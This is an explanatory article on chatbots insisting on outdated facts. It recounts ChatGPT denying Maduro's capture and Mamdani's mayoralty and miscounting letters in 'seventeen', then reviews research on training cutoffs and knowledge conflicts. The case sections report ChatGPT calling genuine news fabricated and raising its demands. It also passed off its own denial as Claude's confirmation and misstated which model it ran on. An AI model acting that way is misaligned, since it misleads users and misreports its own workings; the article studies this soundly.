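ChatGPT could also search the web. When the Tow Center asked it the same question on 5 January, it did so and answered correctly, which suggests, according to the article, that the fault lay in deciding when to search. Marcus had found the problem gone a couple of hours after Barrett's message and assumed that OpenAI had patched it. Either explanation could be right, and neither would have required new training. Perplexity's spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, gave Wired a different reason for its answer. He said the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and given it fewer computing resources, so the reply may have drawn on old data, which a user would have had no way of knowing.

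Nobody had corrected ChatGPT or Perplexity when they gave these answers, so they were not yet persisting in an error. But both replies already contained the second step of defensive behaviour, discrediting the evidence, although Barrett had offered none and had only assumed in his question that the capture had happened. Chatbots are right to challenge false premises, but this premise was true, and the models not only doubted it but also supplied an explanation of how the user had come to believe it. CJR grants that Perplexity's answer was technically accurate because it described Maduro as president "as of late 2025". That is generous, since the answer's flat denial of an invasion had no date. CJR is more concerned that confident denials like these can persuade people that somebody has manipulated them.

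ChatGPT was still unreliable on the subject two days later. For Republic World's *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro’s Capture* (2026), a reporter questioned ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed that Trump had captured Maduro, though Perplexity had denied it on the Saturday. ChatGPT drew on news reports but presented the capture as speculation. Asked next whether a US takeover had begun, it answered "Not yet in the strict sense", as if the capture were real. When the reporter then asked whether the operation was legal, ChatGPT called the event fictitious and said that Trump was not the sitting president.

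Republic World gives August 2025 as the cutoff of GPT-5.2, OpenAI's latest model at the time. Trump had been in office for seven months by that cutoff, so it can't explain the remark about him. The September 2024 cutoff in the Wired test could explain it if an older model was answering. If not, the error resembles the trouble Anthropic had with Claude 4.6, whose system prompt had to name the president. ChatGPT accepted its mistake when the reporter corrected it, which the article calls sycophancy even though the reporter was right.

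### The mayor of New York

In April 2026 two users each published an account of a longer argument in which ChatGPT gave way less easily. Neither account establishes which model or settings were in use, and nobody else has confirmed either one.

The first is *ChatGPT Tried To Gaslight Me and Flamed Out* (2026), an essay by Abe Gurko, who writes on Substack as abewontbesilent. The Times of Israel's blog section also carried it, on 28 April. Gurko was using ChatGPT to edit an article that mentioned Zohran Mamdani as mayor of New York City, and ChatGPT objected that the mayor was Eric Adams. Mamdani had won the election in November 2025 and taken office in January, as Hell Gate's *Mamdani Is Critical of Israel, and the Times Is on It* confirms.

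Gurko replied that the date was 22 April and that Mamdani had been mayor since 1 January. ChatGPT repeated its claim and said that Gurko was confused and should check sources. Gurko swore at it, then threatened to ask Claude and Google instead, and ChatGPT answered, "Do whatever you want." It eventually conceded, grudgingly by Gurko's account. Gurko does not say what changed its answer.

After ChatGPT conceded, Gurko wrote an essay about the argument, had Claude edit it, and showed the result to ChatGPT. ChatGPT opened its reply with a "critical reality check", saying that Adams was the mayor, not Mamdani, and that Gurko could not publish the piece because its whole argument depended on a false premise. The essay described ChatGPT making this same mistake and admitting it. If Gurko had opened a new conversation, the earlier admission was no longer in the context, and ChatGPT was working from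 the same stored knowledge as before. A reader who commented on the essay got the same answer about Adams, then a correct one after telling ChatGPT to search for the latest information.

Some disbelief was understandable in the case of Maduro's capture, which was an astonishing event. A change of mayor was much less surprising, since New York had a mayoral election scheduled for November 2025 and Adams's term ended that year. Even without any news, a model that accepted Gurko's date could have inferred that its information about the mayor was probably out of date.

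### A month of argument about Maduro and Mamdani

The second account, *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* from the blog In That Howling Infinite, is more useful because the blogger published the conversation. The chatbot's English replies contain stray words in Arabic, Hindi, Armenian and other languages, which someone inventing the exchange would have had little reason to add.

The blogger had already spent a month disagreeing with ChatGPT about whether Sanae Takaichi was prime minister of Japan, an office she had held since October 2025. On the day ChatGPT accepted that she was, the blogger mentioned Maduro's capture in a conversation about American foreign policy, and ChatGPT replied that he was still in power in Caracas. It denied throughout that the capture had happened, arguing that something so large would have left traces everywhere, but it did not object to any of the 2026 dates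 that came up.

The blogger had asked Claude about the problem and passed on its criticism that a chatbot should express uncertainty about recent events. ChatGPT agreed and drafted a better reply, saying that it was unaware of the event and that the claim needed checking. But in the same message it stated that there was "no credible evidence" of an arrest.

The blogger then gave ChatGPT a list of sources that Claude's search had apparently found: CNN, ABC News, Al Jazeera, NPR, Wikipedia, the research service of the US Congress, a Washington think tank and a large law firm. ChatGPT answered that the list "does not correspond to reality". It suggested that a search tool had made up the articles, or that the blogger had seen vandalised Wikipedia pages or faked screenshots. It added that years of indictments and bounties had made Maduro's capture feel overdue, so a false report of it would seem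 believable. ChatGPT had a fair point, because the list gave only names, without text or links, and anyone could have typed them. It asked for an actual article that it could examine line by line.

The blogger pasted in a BBC report from 6 January. ChatGPT judged it "fabricated or corrupted", partly because spaces were missing from the byline and the word "ADVERTISEMENT" appeared in the text. Copying from a web page often causes both. ChatGPT also rejected an Associated Press report from April, objecting that it had "internal contradictions" and, a few paragraphs later, that its story was "almost too coherent", although no article could avoid both objections.

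ChatGPT also raised its demands. It had asked for the text of an article and received two, but then told the blogger to stop bringing excerpts and supply something hard to fake, such as a working link, video from the court or an official document. According to the transcript, the blogger never posted a link. But an official speech, Trump's State of the Union address of 24 February, did describe the raid. ChatGPT called the extract an exaggerated pastiche of Trump's style. When the blogger posted the whole address, ChatGPT listed other events in it that it said could not all have happened, including the murder of Charlie Kirk, which had happened the previous September. It concluded that the blogger had come across a "highly sophisticated, multi-format fabrication".

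These replies are much politer than Bing's. ChatGPT told the blogger that carelessness was not the issue and mostly treated them as the victim of a deception, whereas Gemini had accused Karpathy of carrying one out. But ChatGPT still rejected the evidence, and it did not report a search in any of the replies. The politeness may even make the denial harder to recognise, because each reply reads like careful source criticism, with numbered points and remarks about the burden of proof.

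Later that day the blogger posted headlines about an American soldier accused of using inside knowledge to bet on the raid and winning about $400,000. ChatGPT said the betting story was probably real but advised scepticism about the raid itself. It offered to check the capture against reliable reporting. When the blogger told it to go ahead, it showed no sign of searching. It worked "from the material in this conversation" and concluded that Maduro was in US custody and facing charges after all.

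Most of the material was what ChatGPT had been calling fabricated. The headlines were new, though, and ChatGPT was now assessing the whole story, as it had suggested, instead of answering the blogger's latest proof. The transcript can't show which of these changes mattered. ChatGPT still accepted the capture only in a "limited, qualified sense", on the grounds that its legality was in dispute, although the blogger had been arguing about whether it had happened. It never said that the BBC and Associated Press reports were genuine.

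ChatGPT did not extend even this much to Mamdani. When the blogger mentioned Gurko's dispute, ChatGPT suggested satire or "synthetic content" of the kind it had just been analyzing. When the blogger pasted in Gurko's essay, ChatGPT replied that its author was very likely wrong about the mayor and claimed that "even Claude" had flagged the same error at the end. The closing passage was actually ChatGPT's own renewed denial, which Gurko had quoted, so ChatGPT was citing its own mistake as confirmation from a competitor. At the end of the conversation, it said there was nothing to change its mind about unless reality changed "in a very public way".

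On 22 May the blogger asked ChatGPT whether it had changed its mind about Mamdani. It answered "Yes" and said it had relied on old information and spoken with unwarranted confidence. It took back its certainty but did not say that Mamdani was mayor. In its next reply it withdrew part of the apology, saying that it had "overcorrected" and implied it had evidence for reversing its position when it had none. One web search would have supplied that evidence, since Mamdani had taken office nearly five months earlier.

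### Three e's in "seventeen"

On 13 September 2026 a content creator known as Husk posted a video of a dispute that, unlike the others, did not begin with outdated information. He had asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e appears in "seventeen". The answer is four. According to Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, ChatGPT said three, spelled the word out correctly, and insisted that the spelling contained three e's. After Husk pointed out for about the fifth time that it contained four, ChatGPT said "Alright" and fell silent. When he asked whether that meant it agreed, it replied, "No, it's still three."

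The evidence was complete, and ChatGPT had produced it itself, so there was no outside source to dismiss as fake. A later training cutoff or a correct date would not have helped, which shows that a chatbot can stubbornly repeat an error even when outdated data is not the cause. The headline's description of this as gaslighting is an exaggeration. ChatGPT took only the first step of defensive behaviour, which is to repeat the error. In the dialogue Landymore quotes, it did not attack the evidence or accuse Husk of anything.

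During the conversation, ChatGPT had said that it was running on GPT-6. An OpenAI employee corrected this in a reply to Husk, explaining that voice mode still used an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can delegate questions to a stronger model but had not done so here. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), likewise describes a voice model that keeps the conversation going and passes on questions that need a web search, deeper reasoning or more complex work. Husk asked why a user's objection would not prompt the model to delegate and check its answer, which the employee called a "good point".

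OpenAI's explanation accounts for the miscount better than for the refusal to recount. A weaker model makes more mistakes, but this one had already spelled the word correctly and been told what was wrong. The failure to delegate resembles ChatGPT's failure to search on 3 January. In both cases the product had a better way of answering, but it first had to detect that the question needed it, and a user's objection apparently didn't trigger that.

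*OpenAI Just Can’t Beat This TikToker* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that Husk had asked the same question in July, when GPT-Live-1 came out, and got the answer "two". Another user found that the model also miscounted the r's in "strawberry", even with help. OpenAI may have updated the model between July and September, but the change from two to three suggests that it had no settled belief about "seventeen". In September it stuck to the number it had given a moment earlier.

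### The cases side by side

The table sets these disputes beside those involving Bing and Gemini. "Unknown" marks points that the published accounts leave open.

| Case | Date information available | Search | Evidence offered | Who or what was blamed | What ended the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing, *Avatar* release, February 2023 | Bing gave the correct date, then changed the year | Available; none shown during the argument | The contradiction in its answers; the date on a phone | The phone, then the user | Nothing; Bing demanded an apology or a new conversation |
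| Gemini 2.5, programmer's script, April 2025 | The user stated the date | Probably off | The date; the script's output | A typo or the computer's clock | Unknown |
| Gemini 3, Karpathy, November 2025 | The user stated the year; the system prompt may have been out of date | Off until the end | Articles, images, Wikipedia entries | Karpathy, for supposed trickery and AI fakes | Turning on search |
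| Gemini 3, Blair's newsletter, November 2025 | Correct date in the system prompt | Used in some chats | The newsletter itself | Nobody; the trace treated it as fiction | No open dispute |
| Gemini 3, Kaufman's questions, February 2026 | Correct date in the prompt | On | Search results | The sources, in the trace only | No open dispute; the answers were mostly reasonable |
| ChatGPT, Wired's question, 3 January 2026 | Unknown | Available; apparently not used | None | Headlines, social media, the user's confusion | No argument followed; correct answers within hours |
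| Perplexity, Wired's question, 3 January 2026 | Unknown | Advertised as real-time; the system gave the question fewer resources | None | Misinformation | No argument followed; correct answer by 5 January |
| ChatGPT, Republic World's questions, 5 January 2026 | Unknown | Used for some answers | The reporter's correction | Nobody; ChatGPT called the event fictitious | The correction |
| ChatGPT, Gurko on Mamdani, April 2026 | The user stated the date | Unknown | The date Mamdani took office | Gurko, as confused | A grudging concession; the denial then returned |
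| ChatGPT, blogger on Maduro, April 2026 | Dates in the articles | None shown | Named outlets, BBC and AP reports, a presidential speech | Forgers; the user as their victim | A partial concession after headlines about the soldier's bet |
| ChatGPT, blogger on Mamdani, April–May 2026 | Dates in the conversation | None shown | Gurko's essay | Gurko, as mistaken; satire or synthetic content | A concession on 22 May, partly withdrawn |
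| ChatGPT voice mode, "seventeen", September 2026 | Not relevant | Not relevant; it could have delegated but did not | Its own spelling of the word | Nobody | Nothing; it still said three |

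## Where the outdated year comes from

Apart from the miscounted letters, nearly every dispute in the table involved a model that treated old information as current. A trained model behaves as if one particular year were the present, even though nothing in its training text marks one day as today. Millions of people wrote that text over many years, and for each of them "this year" meant the year in which they were writing.

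Van Adrichem and colleagues measured the outdated year in two ways. The implied year is the year at which a model switches from the past tense to the present or future. The declared year is the year the model gives when asked what year it is. The two are usually close in a finished assistant, but they come from different stages of training and seem to work differently inside the model.

### The implied year

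To find the implied year, the researchers gave a model the words "In 1960 there" and read off the probability of each possible next word. After 1960, "was" and "were" are likely. After 2040, "is", "are" and "will" are likelier. The team repeated the prompt for every year in a range such as 1950 to 2050. The implied year is the first one for which

P(was or were) < P(is, are or will).

The rule counts the present and future tenses together because English often uses the present tense for planned events, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled". The five words it counts accounted for more than 90 per cent of the probability on average, so it leaves out very little.

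The team tested 13 base models, which have gone through pre-training but not post-training. The implied year was off from the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average. It matched the cutoff year for four models, was one or two years early for eight, and was a year late for one. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) had proposed a different method, which is to find the month whose versions of Wikipedia articles a model predicts best. That method missed by 2.71 years on the same 13 models.

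The result doesn't depend much on the wording. The switch also appeared when the verb came before the year, as in "The party was fun in 2019". Including months in the prompt reduced the average error slightly, to 0.75 years, although it produced an estimate of January 2029 for OLMo2-7B.

The Allen Institute for AI published the training data for its OLMo2 models, so the researchers could compare the model with the text behind it. Pre-training had two stages, a long one on general web text and a shorter one on a smaller, higher-quality selection. The implied year of the small version, OLMo2-1B, was 2021 after the first stage and 2023 after the second. The training data ends in 2023.

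The researchers then counted how often each verb followed "In [year] there" in samples of the data, and applied the same rule to the counts. The first stage gave 2020 and the second gave 2024. A looser count, of years and verbs anywhere in the same sentence, gave 2017 and 2023. The model's implied year rose with the one implied by its data, which is good evidence that the model's year comes from the tenses people used.

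A model trained to predict text written in 2023 should put 2024 in the future tense, because the people who wrote that text did. This becomes an error only when an assistant treats the date of its training text as the date of the conversation.

### The declared year

For the declared year, the researchers used ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?", and averaged the answers. Base models do not reliably answer questions, so they got sentences to complete, such as "Today, the year is". The figures for OLMo2-1B show how the two years develop:

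| Stage of training | Implied year | Most common year in the data | Declared year | Spread across prompts | Probability of the year named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, first stage | 2021 | 2008 | 2015 | ±2.3 years | 4.3% |
| Pre-training, second stage | 2023 | 2010 | 2011 | ±15.0 years | 6.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 2023 | 2023 | 2023 | None | 60.0% |

At the end of pre-training, the model changed tense in the right place, but its answers about the current year varied by many years from prompt to prompt, and it gave each of them a low probability. Supervised fine-tuning on sample answers then made the year consistent, and the later stages of post-training hardly changed it.

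Fine-tuning could have done this by teaching the model to answer questions or by supplying new text with years in it. To separate these effects, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of OLMo2-1B after deleting every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which left 76 per cent of the data. This copy named 2021 whenever it gave a year, with a probability of only 19 per cent. A control copy, fine-tuned on the full data, named 2023. So practice in answering questions was enough to make the answer consistent, but not to make it 2023.

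For eight other copies, the team kept all the examples but shifted the years in them by a fixed amount for each copy, from 35 years back to 200 years forward. Seven copies then gave exactly the shifted year, and the eighth was off by one. The copy with the largest shift gave the year as 2223. The implied year is much harder to change, whether by fine-tuning or by putting a date in the prompt.

An assistant therefore learns which year to name largely from its sample answers. In Google DeepMind's experiment with Gemini 3 Flash, the sample answers also largely determined whether a model doubted that it was 2026. If a developer reuses older sample answers, or has an older model write new ones, the assistant could learn a year that was already out of date when training began.

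### Two mechanisms

Van Adrichem and colleagues also looked for the parts of OLMo2-7B that produce each year. A language model turns every piece of text into a long list of numbers and revises the list in a series of layers. For the implied year, the researchers found one direction in those numbers that controls the tense. When they copied its value from a prompt about a future year into a prompt about a past year, the model switched from "was" to "will". This worked at the last piece of the year, from layer 4 to layer 22. Swapping a randomly chosen direction had no effect.

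The arrangement resembles the way models recall facts. Given "France", a model can retrieve "Paris", and given "1960", it can retrieve "past".

The researchers found no such fixed place for the declared year. They switched off parts of the model, five layers at a time, and watched how its answer changed. Different parts mattered for "What is the current year?" and "Date today:". The most influential position was often the first piece of text in the prompt, even if it had nothing to do with time. The test found no shared mechanism, but one could still exist, since the team tried only four forms of the question on one model.

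A model can therefore say that it is 2026 while still using grammar that places 2026 in the future. This may partly explain why Gemini 3 called the correct date in Alice Blair's system prompt an "implied future date". But nobody has published an implied year for Gemini 3, and the DeepMind results suggest that most of its doubt came from post-training.

The results differed again when the researchers asked the two OLMo2 models for the latest instance of 18 things that recur, such as the host city of the most recent Summer Olympics or the newest British prime minister. The base versions gave the answer current at the cutoff only 4 per cent of the time. They gave a real but older answer 81 per cent of the time and made one up 15 per cent of the time. After fine-tuning, the models declined to answer more than half the questions. A base model can therefore produce names that are years out of date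 even when its grammar is up to date.

### When a newer fact loses to an older one

A model may give an outdated name because it never learned the new one, or because it learned both and tends to give the old one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) calls the second case parametric temporal conflict. It is "parametric" because both facts are in the model's parameters, the numbers that store its knowledge.

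The study used 8,746 handovers of office between 2010 and 2024 from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The offices were head of state, head of government, chief executive, chairperson and head coach. Each outgoing holder had served at least 180 days, long enough for people to have written about them, and each successor started within 60 days of the departure. One example is the handover from Nicolas Sarkozy to François Hollande as president of France in May 2012.

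The team put two versions of each question to four open base models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. The plain version asked who *is* the head of state of France, for example, and the dated version asked who held the office at a time during the newer person's term. The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the older and newer names instead of having it write an answer. A record counted as a conflict if the older name was more likely after the plain question and the newer name was more likely after the dated one. To leave out names that a model had barely learned, the main results also required the newer name to reach a minimum probability after the dated question, about 5 per cent for each piece of the name.

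When asked the plain question, each of the four models preferred the older name in 53 or 54 per cent of the records. Of the records that passed the filter, 4 to 10 per cent were conflicts. A shorter cue, just a date placed before the plain question, made the newer name more likely in 61 to 81 per cent of these conflicts, depending on the model.

The 61 to 81 per cent covers only conflicts, which are by definition cases where one dated question had already brought out the newer name. It measures how well a second dated wording works on those cases, and does not show that a date corrects most outdated answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the most conflicts, the dated question reversed only about one in seven of its preferences for the older name. In the other cases, the model may not have known the newer name, or the date may have been too weak a cue.

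The plain question is also flawed because it asks who holds the office now, but some records, such as the French one, pair two people who have both left. Neither Sarkozy nor Hollande is the right answer, though preferring Sarkozy is still odd.

Still, the newer name was clearly available in many of the conflicts. When Hossain and colleagues copied the model's internal state from the dated question into the plain one, at the single most effective layer, the preference changed in 72 to 85 per cent of cases. Asking for the "current, most up-to-date fact" worked much less well than giving a date, and produced the newer name in only 15 to 42 per cent. That makes sense if the model can't reliably link "current" to a particular period. A date specifies the period, and the model can use it without treating it as today's date.

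The conflicts were most common for heads of state, making up as much as 23.5 per cent of one model's records. This may be relevant to Claude 4.6, which denied that Trump was president although its training data ran seven months past his inauguration. Hossain and colleagues suspect that models favour older facts because those facts appear more often in the training text, but they tested this only indirectly. They also found it hard to turn the change in probabilities into better answers. When the models wrote freely, they often produced something other than a name, and no method consistently got them to write the newer name.

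### Why the last months before the cutoff are thin

If older facts do prevail through repetition, recent ones are at a disadvantage because people keep writing about an event long after it happens. An election produces news stories in its first week, then analyses, encyclopedia entries, court cases, memoirs and passing mentions in articles about other subjects. Training data that ends a month after the election includes only the earliest of these, along with years of text about the previous officeholder.

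The way developers collect text makes the imbalance worse. Many use Common Crawl, a public archive that copies large parts of the web at intervals. Each new copy still contains many old pages, as Cheng and colleagues found when they searched several open collections of training data for versions of Wikipedia articles. One collection, RedPajama, included a complete copy of Wikipedia from early 2023, but more than 80 per cent of the collection's Wikipedia text dated from before 2023, because the web is full of older copies on other sites. The model trained on RedPajama was best at predicting the versions from mid-2019.

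Developers try to remove duplicates from training data, but their filters miss many. Cheng and colleagues found copies that differed only in spaces or citation numbers. An old version of an article can therefore appear many times while the newest appears once.

The opposite happened with the Pile, an older collection of training text. Its makers deliberately included a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and models trained on it matched March 2020 closely. A model of the same kind trained on a version of the Pile without the repeats best matched an earlier date. Both versions contained the latest text, so the difference came from the number of copies.

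These collections date from 2020 to 2023, and developers may since have learned to give recent text more weight. Newer tests of finished models have had mixed results. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, asked models multiple-choice questions about 2,226 US figures tied to specific dates, including monthly inflation, share prices and interest-rate decisions. GPT-5's knowledge ended in the third quarter of 2024, in line with OpenAI's stated cutoff of September 2024. But Llama-3.3-70B did no better than chance on figures from after mid-2021, although Meta gives its cutoff as December 2023.

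Pęzik and colleagues had tested the same Llama model on news events and found that its knowledge dropped in February 2023 and again that September. A share's exact price on one day appears in far fewer places than a major news story, so it makes sense that the model's knowledge of share prices declines earlier, a difference that a single cutoff date does not show.

### Why models place their cutoff too early

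A model with the correct date for its own cutoff could at least work out that the present must be later, but most of the models checked in *LLMLagBench* gave a date that was too early. The Lodz team asked 35 models for their cutoffs, and developers had published a cutoff for 23 of them. Of those 23, 17 named an earlier date than their developer did, six named the same date, and none named a later one.

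The gap was sometimes small, as with Cohere's Command A, which was a month early. But Claude Sonnet 4's answer of April 2024 was nine months early, and both of OpenAI's gpt-oss models were off by almost three years.

This is probably partly because the training data contains little text about its final months, so the model has little evidence that the data extends that far. Models may also be repeating an earlier model's cutoff. The gpt-oss models gave September 2021, the cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. People wrote about that date often, and later models could have learned it from web pages or old ChatGPT answers. Pęzik and colleagues suggest another possibility, that post-training made the gpt-oss models very cautious about what they claim to know.

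Qian and colleagues found similar caution in individual answers. GPT-5 chose the right figure on 76 per cent of the questions they used to measure knowledge, but claimed to know the answer to only 38 per cent of all their questions. When it said it did not know, it was still right 61 per cent of the time, against about 27 per cent for guessing. Llama-3.3-70B made the opposite mistake and kept claiming to know figures for almost two years after its accuracy had fallen to chance.

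### What a model could infer about the date

A developer can't release a model until its training data is complete, so every conversation with a user takes place after the cutoff. The gap depends on how long after the cutoff the model is released and how long it then stays in service. The time from cutoff to release has been getting shorter, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), but a model can still stay in service for a long time.

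Claude Fable 5, for example, has training data that ends in January 2026. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026 and will keep it in service for at least a year. Over those twelve months, the correct year is 2026 for a little under seven months and 2027 for a little over five. If nobody tells the model the date, its best single guess is 2026, with 2027 almost as likely. The answer 2025 would be wrong throughout its service, even though that is the last full year in its data.

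A model that estimates its own cutoff poorly should allow for a longer gap between that estimate and the present. Claude Sonnet 4 gave its cutoff as April 2024 but came out in May 2025, so if it had treated that cutoff as the current date, it would have been thirteen months behind at release. Some models also stay available for much longer than a year. Anthropic's help page on training data lists Claude Fable 5 together with Claude Opus 3, whose data ends in August 2023.

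So a model without a date should assume that at least several months, and quite possibly more than a year, have passed since its last reliable information. It should expect that an officeholder or two has changed and that users will mention products and events it has never come across. Ordinary training does little to teach this. A model learns what writers took to be the present in pre-training and the years in its sample answers in fine-tuning, but neither stage teaches it to allow for the months that will pass before somebody uses it.

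It is unclear how far these findings apply to the famous disputes. The experiments on the implied year, its mechanism and conflicting facts all used open models, most with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Such work requires access to a model's internal numbers, which the companies behind Bing, Gemini and ChatGPT keep private. Outsiders have tested some of these companies' models by asking them questions, but the answers don't show how a model arrived at them.

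The reasoning about dates does not depend on how a model works inside, though. If the version of Gemini 3 that argued with Karpathy in November 2025 had the same January 2025 cutoff as Gemini 3 Flash, simple arithmetic would have given 2025 or 2026 as the likely year, so his claim that it was 2025 would have been unsurprising.

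## Why evidence from the user gets explained away

A wrong guess about the year would do little harm if a user could correct it. Researchers use the term "knowledge conflict" for a clash between a model's stored knowledge and something in its context, such as a user's correction. In many experiments on these conflicts, models have usually followed the context, even when it is false. This makes the date disputes more puzzling, because models that readily accept a false statement about who directed a film have rejected a true one about what year it is.

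### What decides a knowledge conflict

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 questions, each preceded by a sentence giving a wrong answer. Most of the questions were about films and books, such as who directed *The Dark Knight*. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the wrong answer 99 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each did so 98 per cent of the time.

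Most of the models resisted more if they had already answered the question themselves. In this version, the user replied that a new source disagreed and gave the same false sentence. Claude then switched 85 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 84 per cent and DeepSeek V3 53 per cent, though Gemini still switched 96 per cent. Answers about well-known facts changed least often. Claude gave up its answer on 95 per cent of the questions about the most obscure subjects and 72 per cent of those about the most famous.

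Instructions had the largest effect. All five models followed the false sentence when the prompt told them to use only the document. When the prompt told them to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the sentence 6 per cent of the time, Claude 8 per cent and Gemini 12 per cent. The two open models, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3, still followed it 51 and 71 per cent of the time.

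A date dispute has several of the features that lead a model to favour its stored knowledge. The model has usually answered already, and the name of the sitting president or mayor is well known. A model that treats the conversation as a test of whether a user can fool it may also act as if told to trust its own knowledge. But even with these features, most of the models in the experiment wrongly gave way most of the time.

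The wording of a question can matter as much as the choice of model. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gave 31 models statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. With Qwen3-14B, rewording the question changed the share of answers that came from memory, rather than from the statement, by as much as 95 percentage points. Two users who offer a chatbot the same evidence in different words could therefore get opposite responses.

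A claim's source also affects whether models accept it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on exam questions that the models could answer correctly. They added a claim supporting a wrong answer and attributed it to the user, an unnamed third party, an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool. The models followed experts and reference works far more often than users, and were especially likely to follow a tool they had called themselves. Most models followed a tool's result nearly as often when the user merely reported it.

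This last result differs from Karpathy's experience, in which Gemini 3 rejected pages he provided, then accepted similar ones from its own search tool. If models normally give a user's report almost as much weight as a tool's, a general distrust of users can't explain the difference. A more likely cause is the claim itself, which would have been impossible if the year were 2024, as the model assumed.

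### True news that models judge false

Most of these experiments used false claims about things that do not change. A more relevant test for disputes over dates and events is whether a model accepts a true claim about something that happened after its training cutoff. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,995 such claims from Wikipedia's current events page for 2024 and 2025. They kept only claims that the models had judged false without evidence, then supplied correct evidence from the sources Wikipedia cited and asked again.

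In a separate test, the team gave the models false evidence about older claims. The table shows how often each model still rejected the true news and how often it abandoned a correct verdict it had previously given on every run.

| Model | True news still judged false after correct evidence | Consistent, correct verdicts abandoned after false evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 75% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% | 44% |
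| Mistral-7B | 64% | 28% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11% | 49% |
| Llama3-8B | 3% | 70% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected about three quarters of the true news, although the evidence for it was in the context. Yet it was not especially hard to mislead, since false evidence led it to abandon 44 per cent of its consistent, correct verdicts. Llama3-8B accepted nearly all the news, but this doesn't show good judgment, because it also abandoned 70 per cent of its correct verdicts when the evidence was false.

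Gemini and Phi-4 were also worse at accepting new information than at correcting old mistakes. Correct evidence changed Gemini's verdict 44 per cent of the time on older claims it had consistently misjudged, but only 29 per cent of the time on events after its cutoff. For Phi-4 the figures were 43 and 24 per cent. If models rejected evidence only because it contradicted facts they had learned well, these two should have accepted the new information more readily, since they had learned nothing about events after their cutoff. Instead, they seem to have been less likely to accept a claim because it was recent. Most of the other models accepted new information more readily than corrections to old mistakes.

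Sun and colleagues selected claims that the models had already got wrong, so the percentages do not show how often these models reject news in general. The models also had to answer true or false, so one that would have told a user "I can't confirm that" might have chosen "false" instead.

*RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) did allow "unknown" as an answer. On claims from before 2024, GPT-4o scored 70 out of 100 on F1, a measure of how well it separated true claims from false ones. On claims from 2025 it scored 49, and its verdicts had almost no correlation with the truth. It answered "unknown" for 29 per cent of the newer claims, up from 8 per cent, but still gave a verdict on the rest. With web search, GPT-4o corrected 53 per cent of the claims it had got wrong, and another model, Moonshot-V1, corrected 60 per cent. Some of the remaining errors may have come from poor search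 results.

### A worked example

Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability, specifies how far evidence should change a belief. As *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) points out, it can't be applied to a statement without an assumption about how reliable the source is. In a date dispute, that assumption can determine whether the chatbot accepts the user's correction.

All the numbers in this example are invented. It is November 2025, and a model puts the probability that the year is 2025 at 2 per cent. It might do so if it treated the year in its old sample answers as the present, as the models studied by van Adrichem and colleagues tended to. The odds on 2025 are then 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. When a user writes that it is 2025, the model should update as follows:

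new odds = old odds × P(user says so if it is 2025) ÷ P(user says so if it is not).

Suppose a user would say this with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.001 if it were false, since people rarely get the year wrong. Dividing 0.9 by 0.001 gives 900, so this one sentence from the user raises the odds to 900 to 49, a probability of about 95 per cent, which is enough to overturn the model's belief.

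Now suppose the model treats tricks as common, and assigns a probability of 0.3 to a user saying it is 2025 when it is not. The user's statement then multiplies the odds that it is 2025 by only 3. This raises them to 3 to 49, a probability of about 6 per cent, so the model still treats the user as almost certainly wrong.

Screenshots from the same user add almost no evidence, because someone playing a trick would send them too. If an honest user would send them with probability 0.9 and a trickster with probability 0.85, the probability that the year is 2025 rises from 5.8 to 6.1 per cent. More such screenshots also add little, because they depend on the same person's honesty.

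A search that the model runs itself can settle the matter, because the user does not control the results. If the search has a 0.9 probability of showing 2025 when that is the year and 0.001 when it is not, a result showing 2025 raises the probability that it is 2025 from 6 to about 98 per cent. Karpathy's argument, which BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* dates to 17 November 2025, followed a similar course. But if the model treats the search as simulated too, as Gemini's reasoning traces sometimes suggested, it will expect the same results whatever the year, and the probability will stay near 6 per cent.

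The second column of results shows the same calculation for a model that starts at 50 per cent. That is reasonable if the model's training data ends in January 2025 and it accounts for the months that pass before people use it.

| Evidence | Starting at 2% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| User gives the year; the model expects honesty | 95% | 99.9% |
| User gives the year; the model expects tricks | 6% | 75% |
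| The same suspected trickster adds screenshots | 6% | 76% |
| The suspicious model runs a search and trusts it | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| The suspicious model thinks the search is simulated | 6% | 75% |

Starting from 50 per cent, even the suspicious model concludes that the user is probably right. That leaves some doubt, but no reason to insist on another year. With the 2 per cent start, the outcome depends entirely on whether the model trusts the user or the search.

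The low starting figure is therefore the more basic error. It also encourages the suspicion, because a statement that looks 98 per cent likely to be false will seem like a mistake or a joke whoever makes it. The model could have avoided this error by allowing for the time since its cutoff, which does not require judging anyone's honesty.

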